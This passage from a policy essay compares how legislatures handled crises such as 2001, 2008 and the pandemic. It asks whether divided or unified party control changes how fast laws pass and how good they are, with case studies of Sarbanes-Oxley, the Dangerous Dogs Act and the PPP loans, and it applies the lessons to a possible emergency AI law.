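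Barack Obama took office on 20 January 2009 with Democratic majorities in both chambers, and 28 days later he signed a $787 billion stimulus. This is the clearest sign in the table that party control still matters in a crisis. Divided government had blocked an earlier stimulus, and unified government passed a version about 13 times as large, although the economy had also worsened in between.

Obama still needed Republican votes. The final bill passed the Senate with exactly 60 votes, three of them from Republicans. The Senate's own version was a substitute that one of the three, Susan Collins, had negotiated with a Democrat.

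Something similar happened during the pandemic. In May 2020 the Democratic House passed a $3 trillion relief bill, and the Republican Senate never voted on it. After Democrats won the presidency and the Senate, they used reconciliation to avoid the filibuster and passed the $1.9 trillion American Rescue Plan with no Republican votes. It became law 50 days after Joe Biden's inauguration.

In both crises the two parties agreed quickly on a first law, then disagreed about how much more to do. Unified control doesn't guarantee speed at that later stage. Democrats had the presidency and both chambers for 547 days before Obama signed Dodd-Frank.

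### Why legislators hand over the decision

Posner and Vermeule argue that divided government loses most of its importance in an emergency because Congress stops making the main decisions. Their argument draws on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the 1920s and 1930s who later joined the Nazi party. Schmitt held that legislatures "come too late" to modern crises because they write general rules based on the past while events change every day.

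In Posner and Vermeule's version, legislators face a dilemma. Before a crisis, they could write fair rules because nobody knows who will gain or lose from them, but for the same reason no party has much to gain by pushing such rules onto a crowded agenda. Once the crisis starts, legislators have a motive to act, but a body of 535 people divided into two chambers and many committees can't manage something that changes by the hour.

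The executive acts first, usually under an old law. Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. In 2008, the Federal Reserve used a 1932 statute to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion one day after Lehman failed. Both measures took effect before Congress passed the laws in the table. Roosevelt acted about 20 days after Michigan closed its banks, but within two days of taking office.

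The executive then asks Congress for more power. Posner and Vermeule describe the usual bargain as the executive asking to take three steps and Congress allowing two. After the attacks of September 2001, the White House wanted authority to use force to "deter and pre-empt terrorism" in general. Congress limited the authorization to those connected with the attacks and passed it within a week. House Republicans who worried about civil liberties forced a sunset clause into the PATRIOT Act. In 2008 the Treasury asked for $700 billion and no court review. Congress provided the money in instalments, with some judicial review and several oversight bodies. It also gave the Treasury powers it hadn't requested.

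During a crisis, Congress approves most of the president's plan because doing nothing, normally the easiest way to stop a bill, becomes politically dangerous. The president's plan is also the only detailed one that everybody has heard of, and leaders who delay it are very visible.

Posner and Vermeule give three reasons why party divisions fade in a crisis. Legislators may feel real solidarity. If they don't, the public expects them to act as if they did. A new kind of crisis also raises questions on which the parties have not yet taken sides. In both 2001 and 2008, the main resistance in the House came from Republicans, the president's own party. They held the majority in 2001 and were in the minority in 2008, but their revolt was just as important in 2008 because Democratic leaders refused to pass an unpopular rescue without Republican votes to share the blame. About 60% of House Democrats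 voted for the first version of the rescue, but only a third of Republicans did, and it failed.

This theory explains the two crises well, but it was built around them, and Posner and Vermeule warn that it is dangerous to generalise from them. The pandemic is a useful test because it came later, and it fits only in part. Congress did act quickly, passing three relief laws in March 2020 with large majorities of both parties. But the Government Affairs Institute's *Congress in Crisis is Congress at Work* argues that Congress was driving the response. Congress ignored President Trump's proposal for a payroll tax cut and turned his request for $2.5 billion into a law worth $8.3 billion. House, Senate and administration officials negotiated the deals together at the Capitol. This suggests that a divided government can act quickly either by delegating or through hard bargaining among a few leaders.

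### Trust, and who pays

Posner and Vermeule also ask why the Bush administration had a much freer hand in 2001 than in 2008. They attribute the difference to a change in trust, and reject explanations based on the law, the size of the threat or the amount of fear. Bush's approval rating rose from between 50% and 60% before the September 11 attacks to over 80% after them, but was in the 30s when the financial crisis began. More than 60% of Americans considered him honest in mid-2001, compared with only 40% by January 2007.

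Who would pay also mattered. Most people on the receiving end of the response to the attacks were foreigners, whereas the bank rescue took money from American taxpayers and seemed to give it to Wall Street. Taxpayers wanted Congress to protect them. (Posner and Vermeule admit that this contrast is partly one of perception, since Muslim Americans bore much of the cost of the security measures.)

Their own account lists the Democratic majorities of 2008 among the reasons the administration had to be more cautious than in 2001, when Republicans held the House and almost half the Senate. So divided government affected how many conditions Congress attached, even if it had little effect on when the bill passed. The bank rescue took 18 days under an unpopular president and a Congress controlled by the other party, while the PATRIOT Act took 45 days under a very popular president.

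An emergency AI law would probably look more like the bank rescue than the response to the attacks. Its costs would fall on American companies and their customers, and a Democratic Congress would be giving new powers to President Trump, whom most of its members deeply distrust. By Posner and Vermeule's reasoning, a Democratic Congress would still pass a law after a bad enough incident, but with more reporting duties, shorter deadlines and tighter limits than a Republican Congress would impose.

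### Fifty governors and a pandemic

The pandemic also provides a larger sample, because each state decided for itself when to shut down. Christopher Adolph and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic Politics*, recorded when the 50 states adopted five measures, including school closures and stay-at-home orders, which gives up to 250 decisions instead of seven. They used event history analysis, the same family of methods that Hughes and Carlson applied to bills. Political variables were the most important predictors of timing, and states with Republican governors acted later, other things equal.

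Their result concerns the governor's party and doesn't show whether a governor acts faster when the same party runs the legislature. The dates of the stay-at-home orders give a rough answer. In the spring of 2020, 36 states had unified governments and 14 had divided ones. The first four states to put orders into force, between 19 and 22 March, were California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York, all under unified Democratic control. South Carolina, under unified Republican control, was the last, on 7 April, and several other unified Republican states, including Arkansas, Iowa and South Dakota, never issued one. Orders in all 14 divided states took effect between 23 March and 1 April, counting the looser measures in Kentucky and Massachusetts.

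This matches the worked example of the president and the majority party, in which unified control produced the strictest law in one case and no law in another. But it is only a pattern in raw dates. New York had a far worse outbreak than South Dakota in March and would probably have closed first under any government.

The example also can't be the whole explanation, because state laws had already given governors emergency powers they could use without their legislatures' agreement. In Wisconsin, divided government shortened the governor's order but did not delay it. The Democratic governor had the order in force by 25 March, as quickly as many governors whose party also controlled the legislature. When his administration extended it, the Republican legislature sued, and the state's supreme court struck down the extension in May by four votes to three.

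Comparisons between countries point to a different influence, the example set by other governments. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues (2020) studied when members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, adopted their first pandemic restrictions. They found that governments largely copied one another, so very different countries adopted similar measures at about the same time. Countries with stronger democratic structures were slower to react and more sensitive to what others did. This is indirect evidence about veto players at best, because a strong democracy tends to have independent courts and an active parliament but can have few veto players, as Britain does, or many. The study does suggest that seeing neighbours act can push a cautious government to decide much sooner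 than it would have through its own debate.

### What made divided governments fast

Four factors of unequal importance recur in the fast cases: harm that everyone could see, agreement about what was wrong, inaction that hurt both parties, and a draft to start from.

Visible harm is probably necessary for this kind of speed, but it isn't enough. In December 2012, a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School. The following April, a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Almost nobody disputed the harm, but the parties disagreed about whether guns were the cause.

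The agreement can be shallow. In 2008 the experts disagreed among themselves and could not explain their views well to politicians, and on 24 September a group of economists wrote to congressional leaders asking them not to rush. But nearly everyone accepted that banks had stopped lending and that this could wreck the economy. That was enough for Congress to pass a remedy that many members doubted.

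The most important of the four was probably the harm from inaction. When the House rejected the rescue on 29 September, the Dow Jones share index fell 778 points the same day. The Senate passed a new version on 1 October, and the House accepted it on 3 October. One Republican had remarked that his colleagues would most like the bill to pass while they voted against it, but the crash took that option away. The crash worked like the shutdown rules that get divided states to pass their budgets on time, except that the penalty came from markets and arrived within hours.

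Both parties have to feel the penalty for inaction. The stimulus bill that failed the same week also dealt with a real problem, but going without it would hurt unemployed people over many months, and Republicans could plausibly say that it would do little good. A bill to save the car makers also failed that autumn, but the administration rescued them with money from the bank law, which defined "financial institution" very broadly.

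An existing draft saves time but is the easiest of the four to do without. Roosevelt had Hoover's draft, and the Congressional Research Service credits the failed bills of 2008 with helping the 2009 stimulus along. But the Treasury's first proposal in 2008 was extremely sketchy, and Congress still expanded it into a long statute within two weeks.

### What a capability jump supplies

AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest test network, but the damage was to a simulated company. A capability jump comes to light as a test score, and readers have to infer the harm from it. Some will find that inference obvious. Others will correctly point out that the models ran without their safeguards and that nobody was defending the network.

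So the second condition is also missing. In 2008, experts disagreed about the remedy but agreed that there was a crisis. With a new model, they may disagree about whether anything is wrong, and legislators who prefer to wait can find a respectable expert who agrees with them. Waiting is also politically easier, because the consequences of inaction come later, if at all, and may fall on whoever is in office by then, while restricting a popular product has immediate consequences.

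The early weeks of 2020 may be the closest precedent. The US confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 21 January, when doctors in China had already described what the disease could do. Congress passed its first relief law, for $8.3 billion, 45 days later. Three weeks after that, when American deaths had risen from fewer than 20 to more than 1,000, it passed one for $2.2 trillion. The warnings from China were public throughout, but Congress did very little until Americans were dying. This suggests that an AI incident abroad might not move Congress either.

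Congress is therefore likely to treat a capability jump that causes no harm as an ordinary problem. Party control does matter for ordinary problems, and its effect depends on what the governing party thinks of the hazard. If an AI model shut down hospitals across several states, Congress would probably respond in the first weeks much as it did in 2001 or 2008, regardless of which party controlled each chamber.

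Before a crisis, legislators can prepare only a draft of the response. Posner and Vermeule would say that legislators have little reason to bother, and they are probably right about passing laws early. But drafting a bill takes much less effort than passing one, and a bill that fails can still be useful, as the stimulus bills of 2008 were. Party control may have its largest effect on a crisis before it begins, since the majority runs the committees that decide which AI bills get hearings and careful drafting. Even then, one party may end up using the other's draft, as when Roosevelt's Democrats took a bill from Hoover's Treasury and passed it in a day.

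## Do laws passed in haste turn out worse?

Laws passed in haste probably contain more mistakes than careful ones, but the evidence is weaker than their reputation suggests. The best-known examples are famous because they went wrong, and governments tend to rush laws on subjects that would be difficult at any speed. A higher rate of mistakes also doesn't show that legislators should wait, because the harm a law is meant to address continues while they deliberate.

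### The case against crisis laws

The Yale law professor Roberta Romano wrote the best-known attack on a hasty law, *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). The paper concentrates on four requirements of the Act, a US law that followed accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Act required companies to have independent audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the accounts, and required executives to certify the accounts personally. It also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, and banned companies from lending money to their executives.

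Romano found that legislators missed or ignored research suggesting that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's corporate governance rules would do little for investors. Advocates had promoted independent audit committees and a ban on auditors consulting for the companies they audit for years. Enron's collapse gave them an opening, although in her view the rules had little to do with why Enron failed. The ban on company loans to executives came from a Senate floor amendment, adopted without debate, even though both chambers' bills already contained a milder disclosure rule. No US state required any of these practices.

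Romano thinks the usual bargaining between opposing interests improves laws, because each side has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. That bargaining failed here because the scandal had discredited the business lobby and the accountants, who would normally have objected. Frightened legislators also cared more about passing something before the November 2002 elections than about what it contained.

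Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* summarises the economic historian Robert Higgs's argument that hasty measures tend to become entrenched. Governments adopt "temporary" powers in an emergency and keep many of them when it ends, so each crisis leaves the state larger. Higgs calls this the ratchet effect. If he is right, a mistake in an emergency law does more harm than the same mistake in an ordinary law, because it lasts longer.

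Evidence from many laws supports some of the critics' claims. *Patterns of Lawmaking*, a dissertation on 11,584 laws that Congress passed over more than four decades, found that crisis laws pass faster and are longer than others. Legislators want to show voters that they are acting, so they attach many unrelated proposals to one bill. Most interest groups can't keep up, which deprives Congress of criticism but could also protect a bill from lobbyists.

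*The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* compared important financial laws that followed crises with ones that didn't. The crisis laws often had no hearing, and House leaders often blocked votes on amendments. The crisis laws also had far more regulatory impact. The paper infers that such laws are less well crafted, which is plausible, but it doesn't measure how well they worked.

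According to *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), critics of financial lawmaking argue that temporary public outrage compels lawmakers to act hastily. Crises led to most major US securities laws, but far fewer major banking laws.

Romano's own history gives reason to doubt that haste makes these laws bad. The securities laws of the 1930s followed years of Senate hearings and an election, yet she thinks there is a persuasive case that they were not worth their cost either. Before Congress regulated grain futures in 1921, witnesses explained at hearings why the bill would not help farmers, and legislators attacked the witnesses' integrity. If laws also fail when Congress takes its time or is well informed, the problem may be that angry legislators don't listen to objections, however long they take.

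Ordinary lawmaking is also a low standard for comparison. Rubin (2018), in *Statutory Design as Policy Analysis*, points out that any member of Congress can introduce a bill, that anyone can draft it, and that the text must look ready for enactment from the start. The main decisions therefore come before any hearing, and later scrutiny changes them only bit by bit. A rushed bill misses that scrutiny, but it misses less than most people imagine.

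### Does panic lead legislators to give too much away?

Adrian Vermeule doubts that panic makes legislators hand the executive too much power. His *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (2008) examines two American laws passed after the September 2001 attacks and a British one passed after the London bombings of July 2005. In each case the executive got substantially less power than it had asked for.

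The Bush administration's first draft of what became the PATRIOT Act would have let the attorney general detain foreigners indefinitely without court review. The final law allowed seven days and gave detainees a right to judicial review. In Britain, Tony Blair's government wanted to raise the limit for holding terrorism suspects without charge from 14 days to 90. Forty-nine of his own MPs voted against him, and the House of Commons approved 28 days instead.

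Vermeule's explanation is that urgency also puts pressure on the executive. In standard bargaining theory, the side that finds delay more painful makes more of the concessions. When President Bush's negotiator objected strongly to the PATRIOT Act's sunset clause, the Democratic Senate leader, Tom Daschle, asked whether the president would veto the bill over it, and the negotiator had to say no. A president also takes most of the blame for a second attack, while 535 legislators share theirs, so each can resist more safely. A quick agreement doesn't prove that one side got its way, because bargainers who can foresee the outcome have no reason to delay.

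Fear can increase opposition to new laws as well as support for them. Within days of the 2001 attacks, more than 150 organisations signed a statement defending civil liberties, and their lobbying strengthened the resolve of legislators who already agreed with them. Vermeule also cites a study of environmental disasters in which legislators were less likely to vote for bills tied to highly publicised disasters, apparently because the bills were extreme.

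His argument answers only some of the critics. He looked at three terrorism laws, and the fact that an executive got less than it first asked for is weak evidence that the result is right. An executive might ask for five times too much and get twice too much. He also considers only how much power legislators hand over. A law could get that balance right and still rest on a false idea of the problem, which is Romano's complaint.

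Vermeule says that the results of emergency lawmaking are unpredictable, and that the executive may end up with too little power as easily as too much. If so, haste adds errors without pushing them in one direction. One of his examples suggests that even a short delay may help. Congress's debates three days after the 2001 attacks were full of talk of vengeance, but its debates on the PATRIOT Act six weeks later were mostly dry and technical.

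### When is speed worth the extra mistakes?

Suppose a government can pass a rough law now or a more careful one later. Acting fast is the better choice when

harm per week × weeks saved > added chance of error × cost of an error

The left side is the harm that the early law prevents during the weeks when the careful one would still be in draft. The right side is the average harm from haste, counting only the added chance of error because careful laws fail too.

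Suppose, using invented figures, that a hazard does 2 units of harm a week and that acting fast saves 60 days, which matches Hughes and Carlson's estimate of how long divided government delays an important bill. Sixty days is 8.6 weeks, so acting fast prevents about 17 units of harm. Haste also raises the chance of a serious error from 20% to 50%, an increase of 30 percentage points. If an error does 40 units of harm, haste adds an expected 12 units, and the government should act fast. If an error does 80 units, haste adds an expected 24, and the government should wait. The two options are equal when an error does about 57 units of harm.

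The figure of 17 assumes that the rough law stops all the harm. If it stops only half, acting quickly prevents less than 9 units of harm, and waiting is better even when an error does only 40 units.

The harm from a bad rule depends on how long it lasts. A rule that does 2 units of damage a week does 80 units over 40 weeks, but only 40 if someone corrects it after 20 weeks, which reverses the answer. If Higgs's ratchet holds and emergency rules are hard to remove, governments should be much slower to adopt them.

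Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time. A bill that sits in committee for two months while leaders look for votes doesn't improve, so passing it immediately would add no risk of error. Delay from gridlock is often like this, which weakens the argument that slow lawmaking is at least careful.

Harm may also grow during the delay. If it grew at the faster rate that the AI Security Institute estimated for AI hacking, acting quickly would save about 20 units instead of 17. That narrows the gap but doesn't change either answer in the example.

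After a capability jump, the harm per week is the hardest number to estimate. Two people could accept the formula and every other figure but still disagree about whether to act, because one puts the weekly harm at 2 units and the other at half a unit. The second person would expect speed to prevent only about 4 units of harm.

### Five hasty laws

The table shows five laws that governments passed under pressure. They are well-known cases, not a random sample. The day counts run from the event that prompted each law to its signature or royal assent.

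| Law | Trigger | Became law | Days | Design | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | 2 Dec 2001, Enron files for bankruptcy | 30 Jul 2002 | 240 | Broad act that also created an audit regulator | High early costs that later fell; net effect unclear |
| Dangerous Dogs Act (UK) | 23 May 1991, MPs debate a series of attacks | 25 Jul 1991 | 63 | Ban on types of fighting dog | Hospital admissions for dog bites more than doubled from 1998 to 2018 |
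| CARES Act business loans (US) | 11 Mar 2020, WHO declares a pandemic | 27 Mar 2020 | 16 | Forgivable loans for almost any small business | $169,000 to $258,000 for each job kept for a year |
| Human Reproductive Cloning Act (UK) | 15 Nov 2001, court finds a gap in the law | 4 Dec 2001 | 19 | One criminal offence | No known prosecutions; Parliament later replaced it |
| Electronic Commerce Act (Philippines) | 4 May 2000, ILOVEYOU virus | 14 Jun 2000 | 41 | New computer crimes inside a commerce law | Too late for the virus; first conviction in 2005 |

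The fastest of the five laws was expensive, and the slowest is still controversial. Speed alone doesn't separate the good laws from the bad ones here, but five cases are probably too few to show a relationship even if one exists.

#### Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress rushed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act only at the end. The House passed a bill in April 2002, but the Senate did not pass its own until after WorldCom admitted on 25 June that it had misstated its accounts. President Bush signed the final law 35 days after that admission. Congress had spent most of the eight months since Enron's bankruptcy on committee work.

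The most expensive part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was section 404, which requires companies to report on their internal controls, the checks they use to prevent fraud and error, and to pay an auditor to vouch for the report. Romano cited a survey in which companies with revenues over $5 billion expected to spend about 0.06% of revenue on complying, and those with revenues under $25 million about 0.9%, fifteen times the share. Only ten small companies answered, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but later studies confirm that the burden fell more heavily on small firms.

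Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies and took a milder view. The 1,000 largest US companies spent an average of $5.9 million on section 404 in its first year. Surveys found that the cost fell by 15% to 40% in the second year, as companies and auditors learned what to do, and it fell by about another quarter after regulators relaxed the requirements in 2007. Accounts seem to have become more reliable, and the share of corporate frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% before the Act to 24% afterwards.

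They also found that some of the damage people blamed on the Act had other causes. The number of small companies listing on the stock market, for example, began to fall before it passed. But even after a decade of research, Coates and Srinivasan could not say whether the Act had done more good than harm, because its direct costs are easy to add up but nobody can count any frauds it prevented. Researchers who started out for or against the law mostly kept their opinions.

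The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. Romano assessed four particular rules in 2005, when costs were near their peak, while Coates and Srinivasan assessed the whole Act after regulators had fixed its most criticised part. Brown (2006), another law professor, accepted in *Criticizing the Critics* that Congress had not properly vetted the Act but thought it had improved how companies were run.

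The repair was possible because Congress had left the auditing standards to a new board, which could loosen them without another vote in Congress. Coates and Srinivasan regard this as part of the original design. Romano complained that the Act also moved rules on audit committees and consulting out of stock exchange and agency rulebooks and into a statute, where changing them takes a vote in Congress. Congress has since exempted the smallest companies and many newly listed ones from the auditor's check. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) that compliance is still proportionally more burdensome for smaller companies.

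#### Dangerous dogs

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act has a worse reputation. In May 1991 a pit bull terrier savaged six-year-old Rucksana Khan in a Bradford park. On 23 May, MPs debated this and other attacks, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament. The home secretary promised "to rid the country of the menace of these fighting dogs" (BBC News, *The Dangerous Dogs Act 25 years on*). On 10 June the Commons voted to limit the time for the bill, then held the main debate and began going through it clause by clause in the same sitting (Hansard, *Commons Sitting of 10 June 1991*, 1991).

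The Act restricted four types of dog bred for fighting. Tulloch, Owczarczak-Garstecka and colleagues (2021), in *English hospital episode data analysis (1998–2018)*, found that hospital admissions for dog bites in England still rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 15.0 in 2018. The rate for adults tripled, while the rate for children showed no clear trend.

These figures start seven years after the Act, so they can't show what it changed. The rise might have been steeper without it. Klaassen and colleagues (1996) compared three months from each period, before and after the Act, at one urban emergency department and found that it had little effect on visits for dog bites. A better-designed study of a similar ban in Denmark, *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites* (Nilson, Damsager and colleagues, 2018), found a very limited effect at one hospital.

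The ban may have worked on the dogs it named. A witness told MPs that bites and deaths from the banned types had fallen while attacks overall had risen, according to a UK Parliament transcript. If so, the law targeted a small part of the problem. The Act's offence of letting a dog get dangerously out of control was also mostly limited to public places until 2014. Of the hospital admissions for which Tulloch and colleagues had a recorded location, 80% of the adults and 91% of the children had been hurt in a home.

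An inquiry by MPs found insufficient evidence for the government's claim that the breed ban is essential to public safety, according to UK Parliament's *Changing the dog breed ban is desirable, achievable* (2018). In 2023, ministers extended the ban to the XL bully, using their power under the Act to add types of dog by order. Countryfile's *Two years on* reports that recorded dog offences rose by 4% in 2024. Official figures still don't break down attacks by type of dog, as BBC News' *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs?* notes, so more than thirty years after the Act passed, nobody can say properly whether banning types of dog works. This is the law's most serious fault, and it makes the others hard to correct.

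It is less clear that haste caused it. Lawmakers might have found the problem of attacks at home if they had taken a few more months. But governments have had decades to collect better data or change the approach, and have kept the ban.

#### Loans for almost everyone

The CARES Act's Paycheck Protection Program made loans to small businesses and forgave them if the businesses spent most of the money on wages. Lending began a week after President Trump signed the Act. The first $349 billion ran out within two weeks, and Congress then added more. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the loans preserved 2 to 3 million job-years (one job kept for one year) at a cost of $169,000 to $258,000 each. Only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to business owners, shareholders,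 creditors and suppliers.

Officials disagree about how much of the money went to fraudsters. In 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which ran the program, identified $64 billion of potentially fraudulent loans in it, about 8% of the total. The agency estimated likely fraud across all its pandemic programs at $36 billion. Lenders could rely on borrowers' own certifications, which made the loans quick to issue and easy to abuse.

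Autor and colleagues blame the waste mainly on missing administrative systems. The US had no quick way to tell which businesses were in trouble, while several other rich countries could use their payroll and tax systems to target aid better. Another month of drafting would not have built such a system, and the delay would have been very harmful, since US employers cut about 20 million jobs in April 2020 alone. By the formula, paying out broadly in the first weeks was probably right.

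The case for continuing to do so is weaker. Congress renewed the program in December 2020 and required businesses seeking a second loan to show that their revenue had fallen by at least 25%. It could have required something similar much sooner, once the first panic was over.

#### One offence, two sections

The Human Reproductive Cloning Act shows how small a hasty law can be. A British law of 1990 regulated embryos but defined them in terms of fertilisation, which cloning doesn't involve. The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, took the government to court over this, and on 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed that cloned embryos fell outside the law. Cloning a baby seemed to be legal for the moment, and an Italian fertility doctor was publicly promising to do it.

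Parliament passed a ban within 19 days, making it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Ministers left the more disputed question of whether scientists could clone embryos for research to the courts and later legislation.

The Court of Appeal reversed the original ruling six weeks later, so the 1990 law covered cloned embryos after all. Parliament repealed the short Act when it revised the whole subject in 2008. The Act may have prevented nothing, since cloning a baby would have been extremely difficult anyway. But it had few drawbacks, because hardly anyone wanted to do what it banned and few people disagreed with it. The drafters were also unlikely to make a mistake, since they had only one gap to close and a court had just described it.

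#### The virus that broke no law

On 4 May 2000 an email virus with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" began to spread from the Philippines and infected millions of computers within days. Investigators traced it to Onel de Guzman, a former computing student in Manila. Writing or releasing a virus was not a crime under Philippine law. Prosecutors tried to use a 1998 law about credit cards and other access devices, then dropped the case in August.

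Philippine legislators already had bills on electronic commerce in progress when the ILOVEYOU virus spread in May 2000, and the resulting law was signed 41 days later, in June. It punished hacking and spreading viruses with six months to three years in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 pesos. The law could not apply to earlier acts, so Onel de Guzman, who wrote the virus, went free. The first conviction came in 2005, for hacking government websites, and the country did not pass a broad cybercrime law until 2012.

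The Philippines could not realistically have passed a law fast enough to limit the damage. In the formula, saving weeks has no value if the harm ends before even the faster law takes effect. The law could still deter the next person, but a few months either way would not have made much difference to that. The same could be true of an AI-assisted attack that ends in days, unless the tools that made it possible remain available to others.

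### Worse, or just harder?

Comparisons of hasty laws with careful ones have a selection problem, because governments don't choose at random which laws to rush. They legislate quickly in emergencies, which tend to involve new, poorly understood subjects where mistakes do serious harm. Laws on such subjects would fail more often than others even if legislators took a year over them.

This can reverse the decision in the earlier invented example, where an error does 80 units of harm and acting quickly saves about 17. Suppose hasty laws go wrong 50% of the time and careful ones 20%, but careful laws on the same difficult subjects as the hasty ones would have gone wrong 40% of the time. Haste then adds 10 percentage points to the risk of error, rather than the 30 in the raw comparison, and its expected harm falls from 24 units to 8. Since that is less than the 17 units saved, the government should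 act quickly, whereas the raw comparison favored waiting.

Selection can also make hasty laws look better than they are, because legislatures rush through plenty of bills that are short, technical or popular with everyone, and those rarely go wrong. A study that grouped the cloning ban, a bill of this kind, with the PATRIOT Act would produce an average that meant very little. Selective memory has the opposite effect, because people still talk about the Dangerous Dogs Act while few remember the cloning ban.

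The alternative to a hasty law may be no law, because the emotion that moves legislators to act in a crisis fades fast. If waiting means the bill dies, the fair comparison is between the flawed law and the harm of having none. This comparison favors the hasty law when the hazard is real and permanent, but it is misleading when the hazard passes by itself.

Most research on fast-track lawmaking has not dealt with these problems. In New Zealand, which has a single-chamber Parliament, the government can ask Parliament to sit under "urgency", which allows a bill to go through several stages in one sitting and sometimes to skip the public committee stage. *What's the Hurry?* (Geiringer, Higbee and McLeay, 2011) traces how governments used urgency from 1987 to 2010, but its counts of procedure don't show whether the resulting laws performed worse than others.

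The number of later amendments is not a reliable measure of a law's quality. Legislators amend good laws as well as bad ones, and they kept the central idea of the dogs law for decades without good evidence that it worked.

A more convincing study would look for bills that moved quickly for reasons unrelated to their subject. For instance, a legislature might rush through a bill that was ready in June, just before its summer recess, while a similar bill ready in July had to wait until autumn. Comparing many such pairs would come much closer to isolating the effect of haste. In the invented example, where an error causes a loss of 80 units, acting fast is better as long as haste raises the chance of error by less than about 21 percentage points. The existing evidence is too weak to show whether emergency laws usually stay below that threshold.

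## Are laws made under unified party control better or worse?

Neither unified nor divided government reliably produces better laws. Congress is slower to amend laws passed under unified control, and it gives the executive more discretion in carrying them out. Under divided government, it writes more detailed laws, spreads enforcement over more agencies and investigates the executive more. Nobody knows whether these differences leave people safer, because researchers have measured the features of laws far more often than their results.

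Whether a law is partisan is separate from how fast it passes. Dodd-Frank was slow and partisan, while the CARES Act was fast and bipartisan. A party with unified control can invite the opposition to help write a law, so knowing who voted for a law may be more informative than knowing who held the presidency at the time.

### Mayhew on quality

Mayhew found little evidence that divided government produces less coherent laws, as Smith (1992) recounts in *Book Review*. He also thought it did little harm to foreign policy, and he saw no connection between divided government and Congress's micromanagement of agencies.

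Smith, a political scientist, accepted Mayhew's count of laws but not this further conclusion, because Mayhew had never systematically examined what the laws contained. Congress could pass the same number of laws under unified and divided government, but the laws could be very different. Smith thought vetoes showed this. From 1961 to 1988, presidents vetoed an average of 22.9 bills per Congress under divided government and 13.7 under unified government. The gap is narrower if the count starts in 1947 (31.5 versus 26.1), and many of the vetoed bills were minor.

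The vetoes are decent evidence that party control changes what laws contain, but they can't show which version is better, since a president who wins a concession may have removed a mistake or added one. Later researchers have mostly studied narrower questions they can answer, such as how long a law lasts or how many agencies enforce it.

### Which laws last

Businesses have little reason to spend money on obeying a rule they expect to disappear, so a law's expected lifetime affects how well it works from the start. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress amended significant laws sooner when it had passed them under divided government. Ideological distance between the House and the Senate at the time of passage also affected how soon Congress amended a law.

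This result is surprising because a law with support in both parties should face less opposition after the next election. Maltzman and Shipan argue that a strong, united coalition can write the law it wants and protect it from later change. Opponents who have to compromise probably leave some disputes unsettled, and those disputes come back. But the study counts amendments that strengthen a law along with those that weaken it, so the laws Congress amended sooner were not necessarily worse.

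Outright repeal follows a different pattern. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) lists 89 major repeals from 1877 to 2012, or little more than one per two-year Congress. Ragusa and Birkhead found that repeals become much more common when the majority party is united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority. According to Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies*, unified control only weakly predicts repeal. Repeal is most likely in a law's first ten years, before businesses and voters have come to depend on it. Parties mostly repeal laws their rivals passed, and Ragusa found little sign that Congress repeals laws because they are defective.

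Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found a similar partisan pattern in spending. Their *After Enactment* (2010) followed federal domestic programmes from 1971 to 2003 and showed that Congress ends or cuts many of them. A programme was more likely to be ended or cut as the party balance in Congress moved away from what it was when the programme was created.

President Biden signed one bipartisan law and one party-line law a week apart in August 2022, under the same unified government. The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, passed the Senate 64 to 33 with 17 Republicans in favour. The Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy, got no Republican votes in either chamber. Ragusa expected both to have a good chance of surviving the unified Republican government elected in 2024, because companies and Republican districts benefited from them.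 In July 2025 Republicans ended or shortened many of the clean-energy tax credits but raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%.

Two laws are limited evidence, and Republicans had their own reasons to like chip factories. Still, the pair suggests how the studies fit together. Congress may keep adjusting a compromise law without trying to dismantle it, while a partisan law can go untouched for years and then lose large parts at once when the other party wins unified control.

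### How much the law leaves to the executive

Legislators can decide the details of a policy themselves or leave them to an agency. They have more reason to trust the agency when their own party runs it. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, tested this idea on 257 important laws from 1947 to 1992. They gave each law a discretion score:

discretion = share of provisions that delegate × (1 − kinds of constraint used ÷ 14)

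The 14 constraints include spending limits, expiry dates, public hearings, appeals and a requirement to consult others before acting. Suppose an AI law has 20 main provisions, and ten let an agency decide something. If Congress attaches three kinds of constraint, the score is 0.5 × 11/14, or about 39%. If it attaches seven, the score falls to 25%. On average, real laws scored 18% and used between four and five of the constraints. Half of the laws put an expiry date on some delegated power.

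On average, Congress delegated less discretion when the president's opponents held more seats. But Jimmy Carter got less discretion than this pattern predicts from a Congress his own party controlled, and Richard Nixon got more in his first term from a Congress the other party controlled. Over the whole period, the share of provisions that delegated power stayed about level, while the constraints on that power increased.

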